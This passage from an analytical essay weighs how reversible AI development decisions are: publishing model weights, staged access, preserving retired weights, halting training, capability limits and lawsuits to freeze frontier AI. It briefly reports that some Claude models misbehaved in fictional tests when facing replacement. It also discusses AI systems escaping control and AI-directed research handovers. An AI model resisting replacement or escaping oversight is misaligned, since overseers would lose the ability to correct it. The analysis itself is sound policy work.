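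Trust matters less if careful development yields large benefits before AGI arrives. Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that invest in each round without knowing when AGI will arrive. With *c* at 10, restraint fails in the single-round version by a margin of 14. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, restraint becomes stable once careful development yields about 1.6 more per round than switching to fast development. If the chance is 50 percent, the advantage has to be 14 per round. So restraint gets harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, unless the countries also come to see the danger as greater.

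These results depend on both countries seeing the same risks and rewards. Abraham and colleagues note that a country might face a smaller share of the danger, or that coming second might be an advantage. Other models produce different results. In Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, cooperation between the United States and China would bring the most economic growth, but the two countries sabotage each other in a single-round game. *The Selfish Moratorium*, which summarises a 2026 paper by Roussel and colleagues, argues that a ban on superintelligence can be in a country's own interest under certain conditions. It treats whether those conditions hold today as a separate question.

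### How long one developer's restraint lasts

For published weights, the lag between a closed model and an open-weight model of similar ability gives a rough idea of *p*. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match earlier scores by closed ones. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177.

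How far open models lag depends on the test. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its general index of ability. Its October 2026 study, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag in cybersecurity. An analysis of 17 tests, *How far behind are open models?*, put the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can prepare their models for a public test, so the private results may be a better guide to real ability.

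Suppose a rival's release is equally likely at any moment, and the average wait is 3 months in one case and 6.5 months in the other. The next table gives the share of dangers the company's tests would have to catch to justify waiting, if the rest of the release example stays the same.

| Length of tests | *p* if average wait is 3 months | Dangers tests must catch | *p* if average wait is 6.5 months | Dangers tests must catch |
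|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 28% | 70% | 14% | 58% |
| 2 months | 49% | 97% | 26% | 68% |
| 3 months | 63% | Waiting not justified | 37% | 79% |
| 6 months | 86% | Waiting not justified | 60% | Waiting not justified |

One company's restraint could therefore allow a month or two of good testing, and perhaps three or four months when the danger is in cybersecurity. That is much less than the 6 to 18 months in which Anthropic's interpretability team hopes its research will pay off.

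The true period could be longer. The lag starts when the closed model appears, so a company that begins testing before anyone outside has seen its model has more time. Rivals may also take longer to match a model they can't use or study. The table also leaves out any early benefits from a rival's release, which would reduce the loss from waiting.

But the lag could also be shorter, because an average doesn't rule out a sudden advance. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it promised to publish the weights within two weeks. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model scored 55 on an independent index, against 58 for the leading closed model, and that no model with planned open weights had come so close before.

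A rival's model also doesn't need to match the best closed model to do harm. A report from October 2026 listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that GLM 5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. If open-weight models are already capable enough to pose a danger, holding back a stronger model can't prevent that danger, although it may prevent others.

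These lags also affect how much difference it makes to publish a model's weights. No one can recall published weights, but if an equivalent model would have appeared three months later anyway, the company has brought the harm forward by three months instead of causing all of it. The same is true of the benefits.

### Who holds the option?

A company can always publish its own model's weights later. The option to keep such a model out of criminals' hands until people know more is more valuable, but any developer with an equivalent model can end that option for everyone by publishing its weights.

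Suppose that ten other developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of publishing such a model during the tests. The chance that at least one does is 65 percent, so a company should publish rather than wait, even if the tests are perfect and each of the others will probably hold back. Society would do better if all eleven waited, but if each reasons this way, the model comes out immediately.

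A government can do more if it can stop developers from publishing. If six of the ten are in its territory, *p* falls to 34 percent, and waiting is worthwhile if the tests catch at least 76 percent of dangers. If all ten hold back, *p* is zero, and waiting is worthwhile if the tests catch at least half. The group then keeps the option only as long as no member leaves and no outsider catches up, so the option depends on some agreement to limit what developers build or release.

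Other decisions about AI leave more control with whoever makes them. A foreign government can't hand another country's courts over to AI, so a country that keeps human judges also keeps the option to decide later. Competition may make waiting harder, for example if companies take their disputes to countries with faster courts, but the country can still choose to wait.

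## Can an irreversible choice be made reversible?

A decision-maker can sometimes give something up to make a choice easier to undo. David Collingridge built a theory around this in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. When a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are clear, control has become "costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) describes Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 the car's design was easy to change, but nobody could foresee the problems of air pollution and leaded petrol. By the time everyone could see them, so many other things depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too.

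Collingridge thought trying to predict such harms was hopeless, and instead advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could find quickly and correct cheaply. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) lists four features he associated with technologies that are hard to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and reliance on specialised infrastructure. His cases included nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. Many small power stations may produce more expensive electricity than a few huge ones, but a mistake in one small station costs less to fix.

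Collingridge drew heavily on Lindblom, who recommended making decisions in small steps, but he went further and thought people should avoid any decision they couldn't take that way. Genus and Stirling think that writers who cite Collingridge's dilemma often neglect these remedies. They also think the remedies are incomplete, because Collingridge didn't explain how to decide who is affected by a technology, or how those people could gain influence over the organisations that promote it. They add that problems such as climate change may need faster and larger changes than small steps can deliver.

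Croy objects that nobody can estimate early on what flexibility will cost. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution they didn't know would exist. If mistakes turn out to be rare or trivial, money spent on making them easy to correct is wasted. Croy suggests developing several versions of a new technology and making sure at least some of them are easy to correct.

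### Staged access

A company doesn't have to choose between publishing a model's weights and keeping the model to itself. It can let customers use the model over the internet while the weights stay on its own servers. Suppose that in the release example this brings society 10 in the first period, instead of the 20 from publishing, and reveals a danger with probability 0.8 if there is one. If the company finds a danger, it withdraws access and keeps the weights private. Otherwise it publishes them in the second period. This plan is worth

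10 + 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 200 = 50.

The same total can be written as 10 + 8 + 32. The 8 is the average second-period result of publishing without learning anything, and the 32 is the expected loss the company avoids by detecting four out of five dangers.

| Plan | First period | Second period, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| Hold back, with tests that catch every danger | 0 | 48 | 48 |
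| Hold back, with tests that catch 80% of dangers | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Hold back, if dangers appear only in use | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Give access, then decide | 10 | 40 | 50 |

With staged access, the company gives up 10 and gains 32 compared with publishing now. If the rest of the example stays the same, staged access is better whenever the probability of danger is above about 6 percent. This partly answers Croy, because the company needs only a rough idea of that probability to choose between the two. But a company that had no idea whether the probability was 1 percent or 20 percent could not use this result.

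Staged access helps most when a model's dangers appear only in use. The earlier calculation favoured immediate publication in that case, because a company that withheld the model would learn nothing. With staged access, the company can learn from use while keeping the weights private.

Staged access also lets a company justify waiting longer for information when rivals are close behind. If a rival is equally likely to release at any moment and takes three months on average, a company whose tests catch 80 percent of dangers can justify holding back for only about six weeks. With staged access that reveals the same share, it can justify about three and a half months.

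These figures assume that access does no harm in the first period. If criminals could do damage of 110 through the company's service before the company noticed, staged access would be no better than publishing. Customers' use may also fail to reveal what people could do with the weights, because someone who has them can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, which customers usually can't do. If access revealed only a quarter of the dangers, staged access would again be worth 28, the same as publishing.

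Companies regularly withdraw models that they host. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Anthropic retired that model on 5 January 2026. Retirement forces users to move to other models and cuts off researchers who were studying the old one, as Anthropic's *Model deprecations* acknowledges. But companies usually retire models to make room for better ones. Withdrawing the best model because it is dangerous would leave customers with something worse, so routine retirements are only weak evidence that a company would do it. Withdrawal also becomes harder as customers build more of their work around the model, and a company cannot withdraw copies made from stolen weights.

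### Keeping old weights

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of future models that it puts to significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Its stated aim is to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors".

Anthropic gives several reasons. Researchers still have a lot to learn from old models, and some users prefer them. In fictional tests, some Claude models misbehaved when they faced replacement and had no other recourse, and Anthropic hopes that a gentler form of retirement will make such behavior less likely. The most speculative reason is that models might have morally relevant preferences about being replaced.

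Storing an old model's weights costs little, but keeping the model available to the public is much more expensive, because the cost and complexity rise roughly in proportion to the number of models on offer. Anthropic has therefore committed to preserving weights so that it can bring a model back, but it hasn't promised to bring any back. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz calls this commitment an excellent first step that goes beyond anything he has seen from other AI companies, but says Anthropic still needs to find practical ways to preserve access.

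Old weights could also serve as a fallback. A company that had let AI systems direct its research for several generations could return to an earlier model if it still had one it trusted. But the weights don't preserve the staff's understanding of how the model fitted into their work. The promise also lasts only as long as the company, and it doesn't cover experimental models that nobody used much, some of which may be the ones safety researchers most need. A company also has to protect every copy it stores, though this matters less as a model ages, because a thief gains little from a model worse than those anyone can download.

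### Being ready to halt

Developers save copies of a model's weights during training, so they can stop a training run and resume it later. The main drawbacks are idle chips and lost ground to rivals. OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time to make them safer and more secure, although this put it at a competitive disadvantage (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights.

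These cases show that a leading company can stop for a while when its executives want to. They are weaker evidence about whether it would stop against its executives' wishes or on a regulator's order. A company can prepare for such a halt by deciding beforehand who may order it and on what evidence, and by rehearsing it. A government needs the legal authority to order a halt and some way to check that the company has obeyed. Both kinds of preparation lose value if nobody maintains them. Trained staff leave, companies move their work to other countries, and more efficient methods let developers train a dangerous model on fewer chips, which are harder for inspectors to find.

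Landymore also reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. This is a useful point to pause because each generation of AI-directed research may be harder to reverse than the last. How much the pause achieves depends on how quickly faults appear. Fourteen days is enough to find three quarters of the remaining faults if testers find half of those left each week, but only about a fifth if a fault takes two months on average to appear.

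### Laws with an end date

A legislature can make a law easier to reverse by writing an expiry date into it. Parson argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016) that if governments regulate before they know much, they must be able to tighten, loosen or redirect the rules as they learn. An expiry date goes further, because the law ends unless the legislature votes to keep it.

In the earlier example of a legislature that was unsure whether a use of AI would prove serious, passing a permanent law led to an average loss of 11.2 from failed repeal, and waiting led to one of 14.4 from failed passage. Suppose that the legislature instead passes a law that expires after a year. If the law proves necessary, renewal fails 30 percent of the time, and if it proves unnecessary, the legislature renews it anyway 10 percent of the time. The average loss is then

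0.3 × 60 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 40 × 0.1 = 8.2.

The expiring law is the best of the three. But if groups that benefited from an unnecessary law could get it renewed 40 percent of the time, the loss would rise to 16.6, more than under a permanent law.

Some temporary laws in the United States have expired, and others have become permanent. A ten-year federal ban on many semi-automatic weapons lapsed in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. The Patriot Act of 2001 set an end date for several surveillance powers, but Congress made most of them permanent in 2006. An end date can also weaken a law while it is still in force, because companies may delay expensive changes in the hope that it will lapse.

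Expiry dates are poorly suited to laws against irreversible acts. If a ban on publishing dangerous model weights lapsed for a single week, a company could publish them that week, and renewing the ban would not undo the release. A review date is safer. The legislature has to reconsider the ban by then, but the ban stays in force unless legislators vote to change it.

### Agreed limits on capability

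In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that even if an AI system is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal doesn't specify the first threshold or what a company would have to do to pass.

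Limits like these would resemble an adaptive speed limit for the whole industry. They would preserve the chance to stop before anyone builds a system that people can't control, at the price of delaying whatever benefits such a system would bring. But they need a measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. For a text of *N* pieces, the log-perplexity is

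−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A lower figure means better prediction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one of the measures that the industry needs.

Developers might reach such a limit quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for models released since 2022. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. OpenAI would have taken more than two years to reach a limit 0.05 below its current level at the old rate, but would take about four months at the new one. The recent trend is based on few models, but anyone who set a limit by extrapolating from the earlier years could have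 badly overestimated the time available to prepare safeguards.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's figures and offered to work on shared measures. He thinks perplexity is an excellent research tool but has serious drawbacks as a limit. It is easy to manipulate, and it leaves out what models learn in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches them skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A company that had reached the limit could keep improving its models through reinforcement learning, so the rule might redirect progress more than slow it. Both companies agree that some limits are needed, which makes their disagreement over the measure easier to resolve, though each would benefit from a measure that suited its own methods.

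Even a good measure would not prevent pressure to raise the limits. Small increases could add up, as Lindblom described, to a system that nobody would have approved in one step. A company outside the agreement could also exceed the limits.

Governments could bring in more of these outsiders. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on the same day for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure and checks would help governments find out about dangers sooner, but governments would still need the power to stop a company in order to act on what they learned.

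The AI Futures Project has a more demanding plan, which would delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* reports that the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries would scale up gradually and disclose everything except their models' weights. Verification addresses distrust between the rivals by letting each country see whether the other is slowing down. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, considers it the least bad one he knows of, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He told Axios that it was worth recommending even if the audience was unlikely to listen.

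The plan is meant to keep AI development reversible, but parts of it may work against this. If companies disclose their research and the agreement later collapses, the disclosure can't be undone, and more groups may be able to build superintelligence than before. Rodriguez and Cox also note that under the plan the economy would roughly double every year and only 8 percent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. People in such a country might find it almost unthinkable to switch off its AI systems, even if they had every legal and technical means to do so.

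### When nobody wants to withdraw

The main objection to all these measures is that people may keep the ability to withdraw a system but lose the will to use it. Parson describes how groups with an interest in a technology form around it and resist control. Collingridge also warned of a circle in energy planning. Planners expect demand to grow, so they build more power stations. Consumers then use more electricity, and the forecast appears to have been right. A benefits agency could fall into a similar circle if it hired fewer officials because it expected AI to handle most claims, and then had too few officials to manage without AI.

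In the release example, the value of staged access depends on how likely the company is to withdraw if it finds a danger. If that probability is *w*, and the company otherwise publishes anyway, staged access is worth 18 + 32*w*. This is better than publishing now if *w* is above about 31 percent. An option can therefore be worth having even if people might fail to use it, but anyone who assumes they will certainly use it will overvalue it.

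One reply is that societies have often controlled technologies after coming to depend on them. Parson notes that rich democracies put millions of dirty cars on the road before starting to clean them up. But he adds that catching up late counts as success only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible. He also lists AI among the technologies that are hard to regulate because they are so varied and loosely defined.

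His examples of nuclear power and civil aviation may be more useful. In both, engineers built precautions into the equipment and operating routines, and a fairly small number of competent organisations ran the systems. Flying was made safe without anyone having to persuade the public to give it up. Similar protections, including a rehearsed shutdown procedure, would be possible for a powerful model that runs in a few data centres, but not for one that anyone can download.

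People may also have good reasons for refusing to withdraw an AI system. A hospital, for example, may keep one because it saves lives. One way to tell good reasons from mere dependence is to ask whether the hospital would adopt the system today if its staff still had all their old skills. If it would not, the hospital keeps the system only because its staff have lost those skills.

An organization can preserve the option of going back by keeping the alternative in use, which is close to Croy's advice to include some correctable options. Suppose a benefits agency handles a million claims a year, and a decision costs $50 when an official makes it and $5 when an AI system does. Leaving a tenth of the claims with officials would cost an extra $4.5 million a year. In return, the agency would keep a trained staff and could compare their decisions with the system's. The arrangement would be hardest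 to defend if the AI system became clearly better than the officials, because the people whose claims went to officials would then get worse decisions.

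## Does irreversibility justify a different way of deciding?

A benefits agency that keeps some trained officials can still stop using its AI system, but a company that has published a model's weights can't take them back. People who worry about irreversible choices often want the company not only to delay, but also to consult more widely and compare more alternatives than it would for an everyday choice. Etzioni thought people should make fundamental decisions this way.

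Quasi-option value doesn't justify that extra step. It measures what a decision-maker gains from information that comes later, so it helps determine when to commit. A review makes better use of information that people already have or can get at once. A surgeon about to remove a kidney will learn nothing by waiting a month, but should take two minutes to check which kidney is diseased. A landowner expecting a laboratory report on a rare plant has a good reason to wait, but may have nothing to review until the report comes.

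A good review can even weaken the case for delay. In the release example, publishing now is worth 28, and holding back until the company knows the truth is worth 48. Suppose that a quick review of existing evidence would catch half of all dangers and never condemn a harmless model. Publishing straight after a clean review is then worth

0.8 × (20 + 60) + 0.1 × (20 − 200) = 46,

before subtracting the cost of the review. The advantage of waiting has shrunk from 20 to 2. If the review caught more than about 56 percent of dangers, the company should publish as soon as it came back clean. Someone who asks for both a review and a delay therefore has to justify each of them.

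### Bezos's rule

The best-known argument for making irreversible decisions differently comes from management. In his letter to shareholders for 2015, quoted in NOBL's *How Jeff Bezos Frames Decisions for Speed and Inventiveness*, Amazon's then chief executive Jeff Bezos wrote that some decisions are "consequential and irreversible or nearly irreversible" and called them one-way doors. He argued that managers should make these slowly, after a lot of deliberation and consultation. He called most decisions two-way doors, meaning that managers who dislike the result can go back, and argued that small groups or individuals with good judgement should make them quickly.

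Bezos was mainly worried about too much caution. As organisations grow, he wrote, they tend to use the slow process for most decisions, including many they could easily reverse, and so they experiment and invent less. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos shares thoughts on corporate culture, decision-making and failure* (2016), he mentioned in the letter that Amazon's successful Marketplace followed two failures, Auctions and zShops. A company that had treated each of those launches as irreversible might never have reached Marketplace. In the next year's letter, Amazon's *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*, Bezos added that managers should probably make most decisions with about 70 percent of the information they would like.

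In a footnote to the 2015 letter, Bezos wrote that companies that habitually rush irreversible decisions fail before they get large. He acknowledged that this creates some survivorship bias, since the large companies we can observe are those that did not make this mistake too often. The rule is one successful executive's advice, and Amazon's success is weak evidence for it.

### What a review is worth

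The rule makes sense as a way to save on analysis. A review uses up staff time and delays the decision, so it has to prevent enough bad choices to be worthwhile. If it lowers the chance of a wrong choice from *q* to *q*′, costs *c*, and a wrong choice would lose *L*, it pays when

(*q* − *q*′) × *L* > *c*.

Here *L* includes the harm done before anyone corrects the mistake, the cost of correcting it, and any harm that nobody can correct. Suppose a review costs 2 and lowers the chance of a wrong choice from 0.2 to 0.1. The review is worthwhile if *L* is more than 20.

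| Possible mistake | Reversible? | Loss | Gain from a review | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a dangerous model | No | 200 | 20 | 18 |
| Trying an unpopular page layout | Yes | 5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Throwing away old brochures | No | 10 | 1 | −1 |
| Installing the wrong records system in a hospital | Yes | 50 | 5 | 3 |

Irreversibility is neither necessary nor sufficient for a review to be worthwhile. The hospital can replace its records system, but doing so is expensive enough to justify a review. The brochures cannot be recovered, but reviewing that decision would cost more than it saved. Irreversibility matters because it often makes the loss larger.

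Whether it makes a good rule of thumb depends on the organisation's other decisions. Suppose a company faces 100 decisions with the possible losses in the table, 85 like the page layout and 5 of each other kind. The next table compares five ways to choose which to review.

| Decisions reviewed | Number of reviews | Total gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| All | 100 | −27.5 |
| All irreversible ones | 10 | 85 |
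| Irreversible and consequential ones | 5 | 90 |
| All with a possible loss above 20 | 10 | 105 |

Reviewing everything is worse than reviewing nothing, which supports Bezos's warning. His rule is the fourth, because he defined one-way doors as both consequential and irreversible. It captures most of the possible gain but misses the five mistakes that would cause large losses even though the company could reverse them. Judging every decision by its possible loss would be better by 15, unless estimating those losses took more than 0.15 extra effort per decision. A manager who can easily recognize a one-way door may reasonably keep the simpler rule.

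That excuse doesn't apply to the largest AI decisions, which are few enough that a developer can estimate the possible loss from each. The review doesn't have to be especially good to be worthwhile. With 200 at stake, a review that costs 2 is worth doing if it lowers the chance of a mistake by more than one percentage point. Lindblom's doubts about comprehensive analysis therefore don't rule out a modest review, though they are a reason not to expect much from it.

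The size of the possible loss also depends on whose losses are counted. If the company would bear only 50 of the 200, a review is worth 5 to the company and 20 to society. If the review costs 10, the company would skip it even though its benefit to society exceeds its cost. Amazon paid for most of its own failed experiments, so it was a better judge of how much care they needed than an AI developer is of risks that fall mainly on other people.

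None of this is yet a reason for a *broad* review. If a company's only doubt is whether its model can help criminals, it needs a better test, and a long list of alternatives won't help. Breadth is useful when the likely mistake is to overlook a better choice. Suppose the company in the release example compares only publishing now with holding back for tests that catch 80 percent of dangers. It will choose to hold back, which is worth 40. If it had looked more widely, it might have thought of staged access, which is worth 50. That gain of 10 comes from finding another plan, and a company could make a similar gain on a reversible decision.

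Etzioni recommended breadth because a fundamental decision sets the direction for many later ones. This influence can also make a mistake serious. A policy that guides thirty later choices and makes each one worse by 4 loses 120, even if the company could change the policy at any time. An irreversible decision deserves Etzioni's broad approach if it shapes many later ones or if people are likely to have missed a good alternative.

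### How the label goes wrong

Bezos's rule is easy to distort. In a *Fortune* article applying it to careers, Gupta (2017) used the heading "Any decision can be undone", but went on to describe decisions that can't be. Such carelessness is easy to correct, but other failures come from how organisations work.

Decisions that are each easy to reverse can add up to a change that is hard to reverse. Suppose a company hands one more research task to AI each month, and each handover adds 5 to the cost of returning all the work to people. A manager who considers each handover separately may review none of them, because each looks easy to reverse and reviewing it would gain only 0.5. After 40 months, going back would cost 200, and a single review of the whole series at the start would have been worth 20. The manager can avoid this mistake by tracking the total cost of going back and calling a review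 when it reaches a set limit. With a limit of 20, the review would happen in the fourth month.

People with something to gain also influence whether a decision is called reversible. A team that wants to launch a product has a reason to call the launch reversible, while a competitor that needs time to catch up has a reason to call it irreversible. Such disputes can reach the courts. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes a case in which AI users in Florida and California accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to slow down together. The companies can present a slowdown as time to make AI safer, while their customers may see an agreement to delay better products. Both descriptions could be accurate, so a judgement about how reversible AI development is would not settle the case.

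One remedy is to have someone other than the proposer choose the label. The proposer should also have to name who would undo the decision, how long that would take and what it would cost. In doubtful cases, carrying out the review is usually better. Suppose a team estimates the possible loss at 5, but there is some chance that it is 200. A review that costs 2 is then worthwhile if that chance is more than about 8 percent.

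Reviews can also delay a decision without anyone learning anything. In the release example, a company that spends the whole first period on a review and learns nothing ends up with 8, when it could have had 28 by publishing at once. Illinois's proposed rules on the notices employers must post when they use AI may be a public example. The law firm Faegre Drinker reports that in June 2026 the state's human rights department "temporarily postponed" a public hearing on the rules to continue working with other agencies, and did not announce a new date. The agencies may have been learning something useful, but outsiders can't tell without a date or a stated question.

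A San Francisco judge handled a delay better in a lawsuit against OpenAI. A woman had sued because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. According to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, the judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to give her lawyers the chat logs by 17 April. The delay had an end date, and the lawyers would have almost three weeks with the logs before the hearing.

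### Irreparable harm

That order is an example of how American courts treat permanent harm. Someone who wants a court to stop an action before trial generally has to show that they will probably win the case and that they would suffer irreparable harm if the action went ahead. The judge also considers the hardship to each side and the public interest.

Irreparable doesn't mean quite the same as irreversible. A Vermont Judiciary ruling in a dispute over access to OpenAI's platform uses a standard definition of irreparable harm as continuing harm that neither the final judgment nor money can adequately remedy. The user claimed to have lost income, and the judge said this didn't justify an emergency order because the loss was monetary. The lost months of business couldn't be recovered, but a payment could make up for them.

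Irreparable harm also doesn't have to be large. OpenAI used the name "cameo" for a feature of Sora, its video generator. In November 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Application for Temporary Restraining Order* found that this would probably cause irreparable harm to Cameo, a company that sells personalised videos. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Blocked From Using 'Cameo' Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the judge later banned the name for as long as the lawsuit lasts. Confusion over a brand can count as irreparable because it is hard to price, even though a much larger loss of income may not.

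Courts sometimes act on predicted harm. A company called IYO objected to OpenAI's plan to use the name "io" for devices it had not yet released. OpenAI argued that there was no evidence of irreparable harm and that the injunction against it rested on guesses about future products (Atkins, 2025, *OpenAI Tells 9th Circ. TM Injunction Is 'Based On Guesses'*). The appeals court upheld the injunction anyway, and the trial judge extended it in April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *OpenAI Barred From Using 'io' Name for Devices in Trademark Suit*). Such cases are weak precedents for stopping an AI catastrophe. Since 2020, federal law has required judges to presume irreparable harm when a trademark owner is likely to win, but no such presumption covers the danger that an AI system might escape control.

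The legal test is closer to quasi-option value than to Bezos's rule. A judge who finds irreparable harm can issue a temporary order within days, on incomplete evidence, to keep things as they are until a fuller hearing. The finding doesn't entitle the parties to a more careful trial, since a dispute purely about money can also get a full trial.

### The suit to halt frontier AI

On 12 November 2026 four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes two orders the groups want. One would stop the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than their best on the day of the filing. The other would stop them from letting AI systems independently conduct or direct research into more capable systems.

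Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California statute that lets judges forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. Its opening doesn't use the phrase "irreparable harm". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful, including deploying systems that can escape their developers' control, and says they also consider the conduct a public nuisance. The plaintiffs' main task is therefore to show that the companies are breaking the law. Harm during the case would become a central issue if they asked for a temporary order.

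Permanence still matters to their argument. They quote a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity", and warn of a runaway process that people could no longer control. They also cite Anthropic's statement to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If so, nobody could compensate the victims, which is close to what courts mean by irreparable harm.

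In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt (2026) finds the evidence of safety problems persuasive but thinks the plaintiffs will have much more trouble justifying the court order they want. Evidence that a technology is dangerous doesn't establish that a court has the power to suspend its development. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported similar doubts among lawyers before the groups sued.

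Another difficulty for the argument from irreversibility is that a court order would not bind every developer. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' objection that no other industry may treat its development of unsafe products as inevitable. An order against all five companies would partly meet that objection, because none of them would have to fear the other four. But it would not bind Chinese developers, and Moonshot's best model was only about three months behind in December 2026. Within months, the order might no longer keep the most capable systems from being built, though it would still stop five of the best-funded developers from going further.

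Florida's request to a state court in September 2026 is easier to defend as a way to keep an option open. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, reports that the state's attorney general wants to bar OpenAI from building new models *without independent safety guardrails*. OpenAI could end such a ban by accepting outside safeguards, so the ban would give it a reason to produce the evidence that a later decision needs. According to the motion, defendants OpenAI and Sam Altman have themselves asked the government to "tie them to the mast". The motion was still pending in mid-November. Bot Mutiny relays a Reuters report that OpenAI paused training its most capable models after the filing and would not resume until it had more safeguards. Like Florida's proposed ban, the pause depends on safeguards, but OpenAI decides when it has enough of them.

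### Three decisions

The table applies the five premises of the argument, and the size of the possible loss, to three AI decisions.

| Question | Publishing a frontier model's weights | Letting AI direct AI research | Making chatbots disclose that they are machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it irreversible? | Yes, in practice | Not at first, but increasingly | No |
| Are the effects uncertain? | Yes | Yes, extremely | Somewhat |
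| Will information arrive? | Some, from tests and staged access | Mostly from trying it | Mostly from applying the rule |
| Can someone act on it? | Yes, until a rival publishes | Only while staff understand the work | Yes |
| Does the alternative keep more options open? | Usually | Usually, unless the company falls too far behind | Hardly |
| How large is the possible loss? | Large if no public model is as capable | Possibly the largest of all | Small for most people, serious for a few |
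| Suitable treatment | A short delay and a review | A fundamental decision, then a limited trial | An incremental decision |

Publishing a frontier model's weights comes closest to the 1974 model, but the answer depends on what others have already published. Suppose the loss of 200 would build up evenly over two years, and an equivalent model will appear in three months whatever the company does. The company's decision then adds only about 25 to the loss. A review that halves the chance of a mistake gains 2.5, barely more than its cost of 2. If no equivalent is coming, the same review gains 20. A developer should therefore compare its model with the best public ones before deciding how much review it needs.

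The company could also treat its release policy as the fundamental decision and each release as an incremental decision within it, much as particular grants of aid were within the Truman Doctrine. It would make one broad review of the policy, covering which abilities rule out publication, which tests it must run and who can block a release. Wide consultation fits better here than at individual releases, because the policy guides all of them. The company would still have to test each model, since it can't tell from the policy what a new model can do.

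It is harder to say whether letting AI direct AI research is a one-way door. In the first week, the company could go back to making the decisions itself. But the choice is fundamental in Etzioni's sense from the start, because the AI systems would go on to choose the experiments, the training methods and eventually their successors, and a mistake in the first decision could affect all of these. The case for a broad review is therefore strong even if the company could reverse the decision for years.

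The case for waiting is weaker. A company that never lets AI systems direct any research will learn little about whether its staff can follow and correct that research. It would learn more from a limited trial, provided that the trial can't commit it to continue. Before starting, the company could decide how far the systems may go, how quickly its staff must be able to explain and take over their work, and what result would end the trial. The limit on how far the systems may go would have to cover the whole series of handovers, since each one will look harmless by itself.

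The company would also need to say when an AI system stops helping with research and starts directing it. People disagree about this, and AI systems already write most of Anthropic's code. The second order in the California suit would forbid AI systems from "autonomously" conducting research, so a court would have to decide how much supervision makes research no longer autonomous. A rival with a looser definition could hand over more work while claiming to do the same thing. This makes the fourth premise the weakest one here. The company might learn that it should go back, but by then it might have too few people who could do the work, or be unwilling to fall behind.

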